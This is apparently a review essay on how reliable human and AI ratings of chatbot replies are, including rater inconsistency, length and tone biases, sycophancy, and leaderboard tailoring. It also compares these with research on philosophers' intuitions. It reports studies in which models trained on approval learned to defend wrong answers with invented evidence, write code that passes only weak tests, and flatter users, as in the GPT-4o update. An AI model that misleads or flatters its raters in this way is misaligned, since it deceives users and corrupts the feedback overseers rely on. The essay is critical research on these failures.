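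In the most extreme case, a rater gave 100 to a request for ways to override a nuclear reactor's safety systems and 0 to a reworded version. But the two requests may differ in substance. The reworded one presents the aim as maximising power output, which a reader could mistake for an engineering question, and people scored it 15 points lower on average. A single researcher decided which requests were equivalent. The share of pairs counted as inconsistent also depends on the threshold. In a larger set of PluriHarms pairs, 37 per cent were inconsistent at a threshold of 15 points, but only 15 per cent had a gap at least twice the standard deviation of that rater's gaps.

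Ghafouri and colleagues then sorted the 44 strictly identical PRISM cases into four categories:

| Category | Cases | Explanation | Example, with one person's scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Non-attitude** | 25 | The rater had no preference to report | A polite reply to "Hello": 10, 50 and 100 |
| **Constructed preference** | 14 | The rater formed a preference from whatever stood out | A neutral reply on whether Kanye West is a good role model: 87 and 54 |
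| **Measurement artefact** | 4 | The rater misread the reply or misunderstood the task | A reply that merely repeats the user's words: 47 and 1 |
| **Genuine but unsettled preference** | 1 | The rater cared but had not made up their mind | A reply agreeing with a political statement: 63 and 85 |

Ghafouri and colleagues inferred each case's category mainly from its content, asking whether anyone could plausibly have a stable preference about such a reply. They classified all 18 cases involving greetings, thanks and similar exchanges as non-attitudes. They present this match between content and category as support for the scheme, but the support is weak because they had used the content to choose the category. The scores alone do not determine the category either, since the person who scored the greeting 10, 50 and 100 may have had no preference, been inattentive, or been comparing it with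 other replies.

The sample also can't be used to estimate a rate, because it contains only pairs already found to be inconsistent. Its results fit poorly with the paper's warning that missing preferences are a particular problem for questions about values. In PRISM, every non-attitude concerned either a routine exchange or a factual question. Of the four cases about contested values, three were constructed preferences and one was the unsettled preference.

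Ghafouri and colleagues found that removing highly inconsistent raters reverses the majority's verdict on whether a request is harmful for 18.6 per cent of PluriHarms requests. They grouped the requests by theme, such as self-harm or privacy, and measured how much each person's scores varied within a theme relative to random sets of that person's scores. They counted people with a high ratio of within-theme to random variation as inconsistent, and did not use retests. The less consistent half of the raters gave harm scores 13 points lower on average, so removing them makes the remaining group stricter.

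This measure can mislead because requests on the same theme can differ greatly in harmfulness. A rater who gives 95 to every request about self-harm looks consistent, while one who gives 20 to a request for safety advice and 90 to a request for methods looks inconsistent, although she may be the better judge. The published figure of 18.6 per cent is also hard to reconcile with the detailed results. The majority verdict flipped for 17 requests when only the more consistent half of the raters judged, and for 11 when only the less consistent half did. Seventeen is 18.6 per cent of about 91, and the two counts together are 18.6 per cent of about 150, so the published figure may combine them. The analysis does show that the choice of raters can change the labels. Ghafouri and colleagues acknowledge that it remains an open question whether the new labels are better or would produce a better reward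 model.

*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) reports a very small direct retest. Participants chose between two replies to questions they had once asked ChatGPT. Only one reply in each pair drew on stored information about them. Three days later, ten participants judged some of the same pairs again without seeing their earlier choices. They preferred the same reply in 51 of 75 comparisons (68 per cent). They repeated their choice 74 per cent of the time when they had first called the reply "much better", and 59 per cent when they had called it "slightly better". Some of the other second answers may have been "about the same" rather than reversals. Even so, these participants were judging answers to their own questions, so we would expect them to know what they wanted.

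AI judges contradict themselves too. In *Rating Roulette*, Haldar and Hockenmaier (2025) had three language models compare the same pairs of chatbot conversations three times. Even the most consistent model gave the same verdict in all three runs only 61 per cent of the time. Removing the randomness from a model's answers makes them repeatable, but in a test on summaries, the resulting verdicts matched human verdicts slightly less well than a majority vote over three runs did.

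### How much do raters agree with each other?

*Same Words, Different Judgments* (Broukhim, Weibel and Jolly, 2026) collects agreement rates from earlier projects. Two people comparing the same pair of outputs agreed 73 to 77 per cent of the time on summaries, 63 per cent on the helpfulness and harmlessness of chatbot replies, and 60 per cent on music. These percentages are hard to compare because raters sometimes agree by chance, and how often they do so depends on the task.

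Suppose two raters label two sets of 100 replies as safe or harmful. Each rater labels about half the replies in the first set as harmful, but only five in the second.

| | Half seem harmful | Few seem harmful |
|---|---|---|
| **Both say safe** | 45 | 90 |
| **Both say harmful** | 45 | 0 |
| **Only the first rater says harmful** | 5 | 5 |
| **Only the second rater says harmful** | 5 | 5 |
| **Observed agreement** | 90% | 90% |
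| **Agreement expected by chance** | 50% | 90.5% |
| **Chance-corrected agreement** | 0.80 | −0.05 |

To work out the agreement expected by chance, we imagine that each rater hands out the same number of labels at random. In the second set, both would say "safe" 0.95 × 0.95 = 90.25 per cent of the time and "harmful" 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.25 per cent of the time, which comes to 90.5 per cent. Haldar and Hockenmaier use the same figures to show that 90 per cent agreement can be worse than chance. The correction compares the agreement beyond chance with the most that was possible:

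chance-corrected agreement = (observed − expected) / (1 − expected)

A score of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means the agreement expected by chance. In the second set, the raters never agree that a reply is harmful, so a developer looking for harmful replies learns almost nothing from their 90 per cent agreement. By the same formula, when two answers are equally common, 63 per cent agreement scores 0.26 and 77 per cent scores 0.54.

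Cohen's kappa measures agreement between two raters, corrected for chance. *Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment* (Kraus and Kroll, 2025) recommends Fleiss's kappa when three or more people rate every item, and Krippendorff's alpha when some ratings are missing. Researchers often treat 0.8 as good agreement, and many studies of AI outputs fall well below that. In one set of rated summaries that Haldar and Hockenmaier describe, members of the public reached 0.49 and experts 0.41, although the experts reached 0.71 in a second round. Haldar and Hockenmaier also cite a survey of 135 papers on generated text, only 18 per cent of which reported any analysis of agreement.

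Broukhim and colleagues studied how many raters are needed for a reliable average. They took 100 prompts, each with two replies, and had one group read the replies while another heard them in a synthetic voice. Each person scored replies from 1 to 100, and 94 people gave usable ratings. The intraclass correlation, which is roughly the share of the variation in individual scores that comes from differences between the replies, was 0.24 for text and 0.31 for audio, so most of the variation came from differences between raters or from chance.

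If r is this figure for one rater, the reliability of an average over k raters is:

reliability of the average = k × r / (1 + (k − 1) × r)

The average rating from four raters has a reliability of about 0.56 for text and 0.64 for audio. With nine raters, the figures rise to about 0.74 and 0.80. Broukhim and colleagues conclude that moderate reliability takes three or four raters per reply, and that about nine give good reliability for audio and close to it for text. Even a reliable average may not measure what it is meant to measure.

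In the same study, Broukhim and colleagues averaged each group's scores and compared the winners. Readers and listeners preferred the same reply for only 53 of the 100 prompts, barely more than the 50 expected by chance, even though the words were identical. Some of the disagreement is noise, because a small fluctuation can decide the winner when two replies score almost equally, and the groups agreed more often when the gaps were larger. But switching from text to audio also shifted preferences by amounts that varied across prompts more than noise would explain. A developer who used readers' ratings to train a voice assistant might therefore have a reliable measure of what readers prefer, but not of what listeners prefer.

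### Is disagreement error or information?

When raters disagree, developers have usually kept the majority's label and discarded the others, or had the raters discuss the item until they settled on one. Some leave out items that cause too much disagreement. Kraus and Kroll point out that all these methods assume each item has one true label that mistakes have obscured. This is reasonable for counting how often the name Susan appears in a document, but much less so for identifying sexist or political language, where raters have to draw on their own experience and beliefs. Tasks such as labelling images fall in between, since clear instructions help but some pictures are truly ambiguous.

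Forcing agreement on a subjective task can make the labels worse. Kraus and Kroll recount how researchers at UCLA wrote detailed rules for classifying violence on television. The raters agreed closely, but the rules put *America's Funniest Home Videos* in the same category as the crime series *Walker, Texas Ranger*, which few viewers would have done.

At the other extreme, some researchers would keep every label on a subjective task because no rater's answer is more valid than another's. Kraus and Kroll reject this as well, because people get tired and misread instructions on subjective tasks too. Ghafouri and colleagues go further, arguing that a developer who fits a separate reward model to each rater to respect differences in values assumes that each rater has a stable preference. If some raters have none, their personalised models will reproduce whatever happened to influence their answers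 that day.

Agreement between raters cannot show whether their disagreements come from noise or from lasting differences between people. Suppose every rater has an 80 per cent chance of choosing reply A each time she sees a particular pair. She will give the same answer twice 68 per cent of the time (0.8² + 0.2²), and two different raters will also agree 68 per cent of the time, so their disagreement is all noise. If instead half of the raters have an 80 per cent chance of choosing A and the other half have a 20 per cent chance, each rater still agrees with herself 68 per cent of the time, but two raters picked at random agree only 50 per cent of the time. This 18-point gap reflects lasting differences between people. In general, the gap equals twice the variance, across raters, in the chance of choosing A.

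To measure how much more often people agree with themselves than with each other, researchers need the same people to judge the same items twice. The 68 per cent self-agreement in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* falls within the 60 to 77 per cent that Broukhim and colleagues report for agreement between different people, but the two figures cannot be properly compared because they come from different people and different tasks. Much of the apparent disagreement between raters could still be inconsistency within each rater.

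Even a large difference between raters may come from how they understand a word such as "helpful" rather than from their values. Researchers could ask raters what they understood by the word, then specify one meaning and see whether the disagreement disappears. They could also check whether a rater judges related items consistently and whether her ratings predict her own choices when she uses a chatbot. Kraus and Kroll expect genuine differences to follow raters' backgrounds. For example, people from different places would disagree in predictable ways about what counts as religious speech.

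Stable disagreement can come from persistent mistakes as well as from different values. If two people give opposite verdicts every time they are asked whether one may push the bystander off the bridge, retesting rules out a slip by either of them. It cannot show whether they are accurately reporting different attitudes or whether one of them is consistently wrong about a moral fact.

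## What do quick ratings of AI outputs reward besides quality?

Averaging thousands of ratings removes most of the raters' random inconsistency, but not any shared preference for long, confident or flattering replies. Such a preference is hard to demonstrate, because a longer or more confident reply may also be better.

### Length and formatting

In PRISM, the dataset in which people scored chatbot replies out of 100, up to four models answered each person's opening message. *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) used 29,347 of these ratings from 1,396 people to find which features of a reply went with a higher score. The analysis compared replies to the same message and controlled for which model wrote each reply and its position on the screen.

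| One standard deviation more of | Change in rating (points) |
|---|---|
| **Length** | +5.6 |
| **Relevance to the message** | +3.7 |
| **Lists and headings** | +1.9 |
| **Coherence** | +1.6 |
| **Words of caution** | about 0 |
| **Refusals and disclaimers** | −2.1 |

Length had the strongest association with ratings, but this does not prove that people reward padding. The median reply was only 57 words long, so a longer one often had room to say something useful. A software search of participants' written comments found that 24 per cent explicitly asked for longer or more detailed replies, and 7 per cent for shorter ones. The other measures are also crude. "Coherence" counts defects such as repeated phrases and unfinished sentences, and nobody checked whether the replies were true. When people later compared two replies from the same model, the longer one still tended to do better, but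 the association shrank to 1.8 points.

An earlier study, *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo, 2023), found that raters preferred longer replies only until the replies became repetitive.

The evidence on formatting has the same weakness as the evidence on length. People thought replies with lists and headings were more helpful and more creative, but those replies may also have been better organised. A cleaner test would show people the same words with and without the formatting.

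Before the conversations, PRISM participants rated how important seven qualities were to them, including being factual, helpful and safe. The survey did not cover length, lists or refusals. Chen and colleagues tested whether people who cared more about a quality also rewarded it more. They found almost no connection when they measured the qualities by counting features of the text, such as numbers and capitalised words for informativeness. But people did give higher ratings to models that other participants saw as strong on the qualities they valued. People's stated priorities seem to be sincere, but they concern the impression a reply makes, which is partly created by features outside the survey, such as length. In the same data, people perceived longer replies as more factual.

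### Assertive tone

Tone is easier to isolate because an experimenter can tell a model to change it. Hosking and colleagues gave several models hidden instructions to answer either authoritatively, as if they knew the subject well, or cautiously, as if they did not. They asked raters to mark whether each reply contained a factual error and told them to check facts on Google or Wikipedia. The researchers also checked about 60 replies in each tone themselves. They left out refusals, which were much more common among the cautious replies.

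| Tone | Raters found a factual error | Researchers found a factual error |
|---|---|---|
| **Cautious** | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| **No instruction** | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| **Assertive** | 2.2% | 24.6% |

Raters reported fewer errors in the assertive replies than in the cautious ones, while the researchers reported more. In the cautious replies, raters reported more than half as many errors as the researchers did, but in the assertive replies they reported only about one for every eleven the researchers reported. The researchers used a small sample and knew what they were testing, so the true error rates for the two kinds of reply may differ less than their figures do. The cautious replies also tended to be shorter, which gave them fewer chances to be wrong. But the raters would have had to be far more accurate than the researchers for the assertive replies to be as reliable as they seemed to the raters.

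In another test, Hosking and colleagues showed raters replies that the model had written for a different question. Raters rightly marked these as irrelevant, but they also marked them as less factual and more self-contradictory, although neither fault depends on the question. Hosking and colleagues suspect that raters form an overall opinion of a reply at first sight, which then influences their answers to more specific questions. If so, ratings of accuracy still partly reflect the first impression, even when raters are asked about accuracy separately.

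Overall scores were even less sensitive to accuracy. Refusing a reasonable request lowered a reply's score the most, while factual errors had a much smaller effect.

### Agreement with the user

Sycophancy is a model's tendency to seek approval in unwanted ways, such as agreeing with a user who is wrong. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) looked for its source in HH-RLHF, a public dataset in which crowdworkers chose the more helpful of two replies. They had GPT-4 compare 15,000 pairs on 23 features, then estimated how much each feature affected the choice. No feature changed a reply's chance of being chosen by more than about 6 percentage points. Matching the user's beliefs was consistently among the most influential features, but being truthful also helped.

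They then wrote replies to 266 common misconceptions. Crowdworkers chose between a reply that convincingly agreed with the misconception and one that corrected it and explained why. They usually preferred the correction, but less reliably when the misconception was harder to recognise. These raters did not hold the mistaken beliefs and could not look anything up, so the experiment tests whether people fall for a persuasive falsehood, not whether they enjoy hearing that they are right. On the second question, *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) reports earlier findings that users rated sycophantic answers higher in quality and were more willing to use them again.

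But agreement is often the correct response, so a rater who rewards it may be rewarding accuracy. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, therefore assessed the user's claim as well as the reply. They had a language model rate each reply on a seven-step scale, from strongly challenging the user to explicitly endorsing what the user said, and judge whether the user's claim was valid. In two checks, the model's verdicts on whether a reply agreed inappropriately matched human judgements about 92 per cent of the time. They used this method on HH-RLHF, votes from Chatbot Arena, and Community Alignment, a dataset with raters from five countries.

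| Dataset | Preferred reply agreed more | Equal | Preferred reply agreed less |
|---|---|---|---|
| **HH-RLHF** | 35.5% | 39.6% | 24.9% |
| **Chatbot Arena** | 28.4% | 51.8% | 19.8% |
| **Community Alignment** | 15.8% | 69.8% | 14.3% |

Excluding ties, people chose the more agreeable reply about 59 per cent of the time in the first two datasets and 52 per cent in the third. Much of this preference concerned claims that deserved agreement. But when the user made an invalid moral or interpersonal claim, Chatbot Arena voters still favoured the more agreeable reply by 23 percentage points. The margin was 3 points in HH-RLHF, while people in Community Alignment favoured the less agreeable reply by 2 points.

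Bhattacharjee and colleagues suggest that differences in the rating task explain part of the contrast. Chatbot Arena voters judge answers to their own questions, HH-RLHF raters imagine having asked them, and Community Alignment was designed to study differences in values. The datasets also contain different questions and models, so this explanation is only a plausible guess. Still, the average bias towards flattery is small and concentrated in certain kinds of conversation, which is evidence against the idea that people reward flattery everywhere.

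### When the rating becomes the target

A small bias matters more in AI than in philosophy because developers search for outputs that score well. If people are slightly too ready to say that characters in stories lack knowledge, philosophers will be slightly wrong about some cases, but Wanda's story stays the same. Training a model to earn high ratings will reinforce whatever raises them, including features unrelated to quality. This is an example of Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure becomes less accurate once people make it a target. A philosopher who tries out a hundred stories and publishes the most striking one runs a milder version of the same risk.

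A simple model shows how much a bias can matter. Suppose that

rating = quality + 0.5 × length

where quality and length are independent and each follows a normal distribution with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. We generate 100 outputs and keep the one with the highest rating. The calculation takes three steps:

1. The variance of the ratings is 1² + 0.5² = 1.25, so their standard deviation is about 1.12.
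2. The highest of 100 independent draws from a normal distribution lies, on average, about 2.51 standard deviations above the mean. The winning rating is therefore about 2.51 × 1.12 = 2.80.
3. Quality contributes 1/1.25, or 80 per cent, of the variance, so it accounts on average for 80 per cent of the winning rating, which is 2.24. The other 0.56 comes from length, and since each unit of length adds only half a point, the winner is 1.12 standard deviations longer than average.

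Selection therefore raises quality by about 2.2 standard deviations and length by 1.1. Without the bias, it would raise quality by 2.5. The loss of quality is modest, but the selected output is longer than about 87 per cent of the outputs, even though nobody asked for long answers.

The result is much worse if the outputs barely differ in quality. Suppose that the standard deviation of quality is only 0.2, perhaps because the question is too hard for the model and all its answers are about equally poor:

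| | Quality gained | Length gained |
|---|---|---|
| **No length bias** | 2.5 | 0 |
| **Length bias of 0.5** | 2.2 | 1.1 |
| **Same bias, but quality varies a fifth as much** | 0.2 | 2.3 |

In the bottom row, selection mostly increases length because there is little else for it to increase. The raters are no more biased than those in the middle row.

Sharma and colleagues told a model to be sycophantic, generated 4,096 replies to each misconception, and used the reward model behind Anthropic's Claude 2 to pick the best. For the hardest misconceptions, the winning reply was sycophantic about 75 per cent of the time. A judge that always preferred the truth would have cut this to about 25 per cent, so truthful replies were usually available. But when they used the same reward model to pick the best of up to 32 replies from a model without those instructions, two of three kinds of sycophancy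 became less common. Selection can thus reduce a fault that raters sometimes reward, if they also reward truthfulness and the model produces enough truthful replies.

### Training against hurried raters

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested whether training a model on ratings makes its mistakes harder to spot. In one task, the model answered a question about a story and argued for its answer. Raters could see the story and had three minutes to decide which of two answers was correct. The stories averaged about 5,000 tokens (words or parts of words), too long to read carefully in that time. In the other task, the model wrote a program, and students with programming experience had ten minutes to decide whether it worked.

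Training raised the share of outputs that raters approved by 6 to 14 percentage points, but hardly changed the share that were correct. On story questions that the model got wrong both before and after training, raters' acceptance of its answers rose from 41 to 65 per cent. When the reward came from a model trained on Chatbot Arena votes instead of ratings made for this task, acceptance rose from 47 to 70 per cent. Acceptance of wrong programs rose by 18 points. The trained model had learned to defend wrong answers with selective or invented evidence, and its programs passed the simple tests that raters tend to write but failed harder ones.

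In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF'*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll question how far these results apply to ordinary training. They found that the code cut each story to about 480 tokens before giving it to the model being trained. In 86 to 88 per cent of cases, GPT-4o judged the remaining text insufficient to answer the question, so the model could rarely work out the right answer. The reward model could not have recognised a right answer either, because it was not given the story at all. This resembles the bottom row of the table above, with persuasiveness in place of length.

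Chandna and colleagues then repeated the training for the story task with Chatbot Arena rewards. They used a newer model, let it reason before answering, and gave the full text to both that model and the reward model. Accuracy rose from 49 to 72 per cent, whereas in the original experiment it had stayed at about 50. When they kept the newer model but went back to shortened stories, accuracy hardly improved. They did not test the other two set-ups or repeat the study with human raters, so they have not shown that the better-informed model would mislead people less.

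Wen and colleagues defended the missing text as deliberate, because real raters often cannot check a long document either. That is true of many raters, but a developer would normally let the model read the story. The original experiment is therefore better evidence about tasks where neither the model nor the reward can track the truth than about RLHF in general. Such tasks may become more common as AI systems take on work that is harder to check.

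### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

Chandna and colleagues accept that training on people's approval creates an incentive to mislead them, and that this has already happened in products optimised for user feedback. The best-known example of such training going wrong is an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, which OpenAI released on 25 April 2025 and began to withdraw three days later. The company explained what had happened in two posts, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* and *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*. The updated model flattered people, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions.

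OpenAI had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of replies. It still considered these ratings useful, since a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong. But it concluded that user feedback can favour agreeable replies, and that the changes in the update had together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

OpenAI's automated evaluations of the update looked good, but none of those it used to decide on releases specifically measured sycophancy. Users also seemed to like the new model in A/B tests, which give some users the new version and compare their reactions with everyone else's. Some expert testers had said that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. OpenAI gave more weight to the users' reactions and released the update, which it later called the wrong decision.

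In this episode, users' reactions may have accurately reflected what they liked, but they were a poor guide to whether the model was good for them. Users rate one reply at a time, and a single flattering reply may be pleasant and harmless. The damage comes from many such replies, or from what someone does after the conversation ends. OpenAI concluded that it had focused too much on short-term feedback.

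The testers' misgivings were also quick impressions, but they turned out to be better evidence than the favourable numbers. The testers did not identify the problem as sycophancy, and some were more concerned about tone and style. A vague sense that something is wrong can therefore be evidence before anyone can say what is wrong. The strength of that evidence depends on how often testers have similar misgivings about updates that turn out to be fine, a figure OpenAI's accounts do not include.

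### Public-vote leaderboards

Chatbot Arena ranks models by fitting the Bradley–Terry formula to visitors' votes, so a model gains more from beating a strong opponent than a weak one. It scales the scores so that a 400-point gap means odds of 10 to 1. A model 100 points ahead should therefore win about 64 per cent of the contests that don't end in a tie. A model 10 points ahead should win about 51 per cent, so two models can be several places apart and still be almost equally popular.

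In August 2024 the operators introduced an adjustment for style. They added terms to the formula to estimate how much differences in length and in the number of headings, lists and bold passages affect the vote. A model's adjusted score estimates how it would do against an opponent that wrote in the same style. Length had a far larger effect than the other features. After the adjustment, GPT-4o mini and Grok-2 mini fell in the ranking, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 405B rose.

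Such an adjustment may discount some of a good model's quality as style if its answers are longer because they contain more useful content. It also leaves in place any bias it does not measure, such as the bias towards agreeing with invalid moral claims that Bhattacharjee and colleagues found.

Developers can also tailor models to the voters. In April 2025, Meta entered an experimental version of Llama 4 Maverick that it had optimised for conversation, and it took second place. Meta's public version later ranked about thirtieth. The operators said that Meta had not followed the policy as they expected, and published some of the contests so that people could judge for themselves.

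Later that month, Singh, Nan and colleagues argued in *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) that the rules favoured large companies. Some developers could test many versions privately and publish only the best result, and Meta had tested 27 before releasing Llama 4. Even if 27 versions are equally good, luck will make the best score about 20 points too high on average when each score has a standard error of 10 points. Singh and colleagues also argued that the large companies received far more of the site's data, which they could use to train models for the kinds of questions voters ask.

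The operators disputed several of the paper's figures and defended private testing as a way for developers to learn what people prefer. They argued that a company does not treat its rivals unfairly by submitting more versions than they do. They also stressed that the ranking reflects a constant supply of new votes. Scoring the released model only on new votes removes the part of the advantage that comes from luck, but not the part that comes from tailoring, because new voters will probably have the same tastes as the old ones.

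Votes also have advantages over a fixed test. There are enough of them to keep random error small, and the questions come from people who want an answer, so a developer cannot memorise the questions in advance. Researchers still rely on these votes. Wen and colleagues trained a reward model on votes from Chatbot Arena, and Bhattacharjee and colleagues were using them as a main source of preference data in October 2026. Any bias in the votes can therefore affect models trained on them as well as the ranking.

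Some evidence also suggests that voters judge well. In *Chatbot Arena* (2024), Chiang, Zheng and colleagues had experts, all Berkeley graduate students, rejudge a sample of the site's contests and check the facts. Voters agreed with the experts 72 to 83 per cent of the time, and the experts agreed with each other about 79 to 90 per cent of the time, so by that measure an anonymous visitor was only slightly worse than a second expert. But the sample pitted GPT-4 Turbo against a few other models, some of them much weaker, and judges agree more easily on such contests than on those between two leading models.

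## Are experts' first reactions better evidence?

Most of the people who gave unstable verdicts in these experiments had no training in philosophy, and many were undergraduates. Some philosophers therefore deny that the results count against their own practice. Kirk Ludwig points out that nobody distrusts mathematicians' judgements about infinite series because the public is bad at making such judgements. Philosophers may also be better than the public at judging philosophical cases, for instance because they notice ambiguities in a story or see which of its details matter. This argument is known as the expertise defence.

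Weinberg, Gonnerman and colleagues (2010), in *Are philosophers expert intuiters?*, reply that the defence depends on the empirical claim that philosophical training protects people from the mistakes untrained people make. They accept that philosophers may be unusually good at analysing texts and assessing arguments. But someone can be excellent at finding the gap in an argument and no better than anyone else at judging whether Wanda knows the time. Weinberg and colleagues reviewed psychologists' research on expertise and found no good reason to believe that training improves this kind of judgement. Other philosophers, including Williamson, think the critics bear the burden of proof.

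### When to trust an expert's quick verdict

Kahneman and Klein (2009), in *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise*, asked when to trust an expert's intuition. Kahneman was best known for studying errors of judgement, while Klein had studied people such as fire commanders, who often make good decisions in seconds. They agreed on two conditions. The environment must be regular enough that the cues an expert notices predict what happens. The expert must also have had a chance to learn those cues through long practice with prompt, clear feedback. They warned that an expert can feel confident even when neither condition holds.

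Chess masters meet both conditions. The rules never change, and a player can use a computer to check within seconds whether a move was good. According to Horvath, a typical international master has a 97 per cent chance of beating an average club player and about a 0.6 per cent chance of losing.

A philosopher's position is less favourable. Everyday life corrects some of our verdicts about knowledge. If I say you know where the keys are and you can't find them, I learn that I was wrong. But everyone gets this feedback, and it does not cover cases like Wanda's. She will catch her train whether or not she knows it is 4:15, so nothing that happens later can show which verdict was right. A philosopher mostly learns whether her colleagues agree with her, and if they all share a mistake, their agreement will reinforce it.

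In *Expecting moral philosophers to be reliable*, Andow (2015) argues that philosophers get enough feedback on the quality of their intuitions. This is plausible for errors such as misreading a story or overlooking a detail, which a colleague can point out at once. It is less clear what could correct a mistaken verdict that the colleague shares.

For someone who rates AI replies, the answer depends on the task. A rater who checks dates in chatbot replies can improve quickly if the developer tells her which ones she got wrong. If her job is to pick the kinder of two replies, the developer may only have other raters' choices to compare hers with. She can then learn to predict the majority's choices, but this makes her a better judge of kindness only if the majority judges kindness well.

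### Experiments on philosophers

Horvath distinguishes two kinds of expertise that philosophers might have. They might judge cases far more accurately than other people, as chess masters do with chess positions, or they might only be better at resisting irrelevant influences. Nobody has a list of correct verdicts to check philosophers' judgements against, but he argues that if they were far more accurate, their verdicts should at least differ greatly from laypeople's.

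Researchers have found few such differences. In 2012 Machery reported that 84 per cent of philosophers of language and 77 per cent of laypeople gave Kripke's answer about Gödel, but the difference was not statistically significant. Laypeople in the pooled studies divided almost evenly, so this group may not have been typical. In 2016 Horvath and Alex Wiegmann compared laypeople with specialists in the theory of knowledge. Some of their stories were about a person who correctly recognises an object, such as a barn, without realising that it is surrounded by fakes. The usual textbook answer is that she does not know she is looking at a barn. On average, both groups said that she does know, though the specialists were sharply divided.

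These comparisons do not rule out a smaller advantage for experts. If most laypeople already judge a case correctly, experts have little room to do better. And a chess master's advantage looks enormous partly because small advantages on each move add up over a game. Researchers can more easily test whether experts resist irrelevant influences.

In Schwitzgebel and Cushman's *Expertise in Moral Reasoning?* (2012), philosophers, other academics and people without advanced degrees judged pairs of moral cases in different orders. Some pairs resembled Switch and Push. Others compared a drunk driver who hits a tree with one who hits a girl, or snatching away a drowning person's life vest with failing to offer one's own. Order affected all three groups about equally. Schwitzgebel's *The Instability of Philosophers' Judgments about Hypothetical Moral Scenarios* (2011) reports a shift of 19 percentage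 points on the trolley-type pairs among philosophers, and 25 among those with a PhD in ethics.

The order of the cases also seemed to affect which principles philosophers endorsed. The doctrine of double effect implies that using someone's death as a means of saving others is worse than causing it as a side effect, which would explain why Push seems worse than Switch. Among philosophers, 62 per cent endorsed the doctrine after one order and 46 per cent after the other. Schwitzgebel and Cushman suspected that philosophers were using their training to find principles that fitted verdicts they had reached partly because of the order.

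Schwitzgebel and Cushman tested expertise under more favourable conditions in a larger experiment, reported in *Philosophers' biased judgments persist despite training, expertise and reflection* (2015). They recruited 497 people with graduate degrees in philosophy, 94 per cent of whom had PhDs, and 921 people with graduate degrees in other subjects. Participants rated Switch and either Push or Drop from 1 (extremely good) to 7 (extremely bad). In Drop, someone pulls a lever to drop a person into the runaway boxcar's path. Participants then faced two choices like the one in the "Asian disease" problem, one with outcomes described as lives saved and the other as deaths.

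Half of the participants were in a reflection condition. They were asked to consider arguments on both sides, variants of the case and other ways of describing it, and they could not answer for 15 seconds after reading each case. Their median time for the first trolley case was 98 seconds, compared with 49 seconds for the other participants.

Across the whole sample, people gave Switch an average rating of 3.2 when they read it first and 4.2 when they read it second, so the order moved the average from slightly good to slightly bad. Philosophers were not detectably less susceptible to this effect than other academics, and reflection did not detectably reduce it. But reflection did make people less likely to give both trolley cases the same rating (39 per cent of those who had to reflect did so, compared with 54 per cent of the others).

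| Group | Answer | Condition that raised it | Other condition | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Philosophers** | Chose the gamble | 79% (deaths) | 32% (lives saved) | 47 |
| **Other academics** | Chose the gamble | 83% (deaths) | 43% (lives saved) | 40 |
| **Philosophy professors who specialise in ethics** | Rated both trolley cases the same | 56% (Switch second) | 26% (Switch first) | 30 |
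| **All other philosophers** | Rated both trolley cases the same | 52% (Switch second) | 42% (Switch first) | 10 |

The larger gaps for philosophers and for ethics specialists could be due to chance, so the experiment does not show that expertise makes people more susceptible to wording. But if the same option is right under both wordings, and each wording is equally common, the philosophers' average accuracy on the first disaster problem was at most 56 per cent.

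Horne and Livengood's proposal that order effects in such experiments come from learning is also harder to apply here, because 77 per cent of the philosophers already knew about trolley problems and the doctrine of double effect.

The earlier result about principles did not replicate. This time 59 per cent of philosophers endorsed the doctrine of double effect after reading Switch first, and 62 per cent after reading it second. There was some sign of influence on another principle, since 32 per cent of the philosophers who had read Drop said that harming someone face to face is morally better than harming them less personally, compared with 22 per cent of those who had read Push. The evidence that order affects philosophers' verdicts is therefore strong, but it is mixed on whether unstable verdicts carry over into their principles.

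### Five biases at once

A few trolley and disaster problems are a narrow test of a whole profession, so Horvath and Wiegmann, in *Intuitive Expertise in Moral Judgments*, tested moral philosophers and laypeople for five biases, using a different moral story for each. In one story, all participants first read that Carl can make loud noises to divert a shark from five swimmers, but that the shark will then kill a fisherman. Some then rated the claim that Carl should make loud noises, "which will result in the five swimmers being saved", while others rated a version that gave the fisherman being killed as the result.

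Across the five stories, the changes in presentation significantly affected both philosophers and laypeople. The effect was somewhat larger for laypeople, but the difference was not significant. The philosophers' clearest bias was in a version of the "Asian disease" problem. In the shark story, only laypeople showed a significant effect, which Horvath and Wiegmann regard as a real advantage for philosophers. This is weaker evidence of an advantage than it seems, because an effect can reach significance in one group and just miss it in another even if the groups hardly differ. Wiegmann also acknowledged that the shark result would not remain significant after correcting for testing several stories.

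They found that describing an action in the first rather than the third person had no effect on either group. An earlier study had found an effect among philosophers, so some claims of bias in experts have held up no better than the claims about disgust in laypeople. But training does not always help, even with familiar problems. In another study that Horvath describes, ethicists judged whether to push a person in front of a train or do nothing. Seeing the case first with four additional options affected their verdicts on these two, although both were available in either version. The effect on laypeople was not significant.

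### Did the experiments test the right skill?

Rini, in *How not to test for philosophical expertise*, argues that famous cases are a poor test of expertise. A philosopher who has taught the trolley problem for years already has an opinion about it. In a survey she would sensibly report that opinion, so the order of the questions should make no difference, whether or not her intuitions are any good. Since order did make a difference, perhaps some participants were not really experts, or had never settled on an opinion. Rini thinks fleeting or uncertain reactions best explain the results, whereas philosophers try to build their theories on considered judgements.

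Schwitzgebel and Cushman's 2015 experiment is relevant to this objection because they asked participants whether they had held a stable opinion beforehand. Forty per cent of the philosophers said they had held one about trolley problems and double effect, and order affected them no less than the others. They may have been wrong about how stable their opinions were, but in that case philosophers cannot easily tell which of their own judgements are considered ones, and Rini accepts that this would be a problem.

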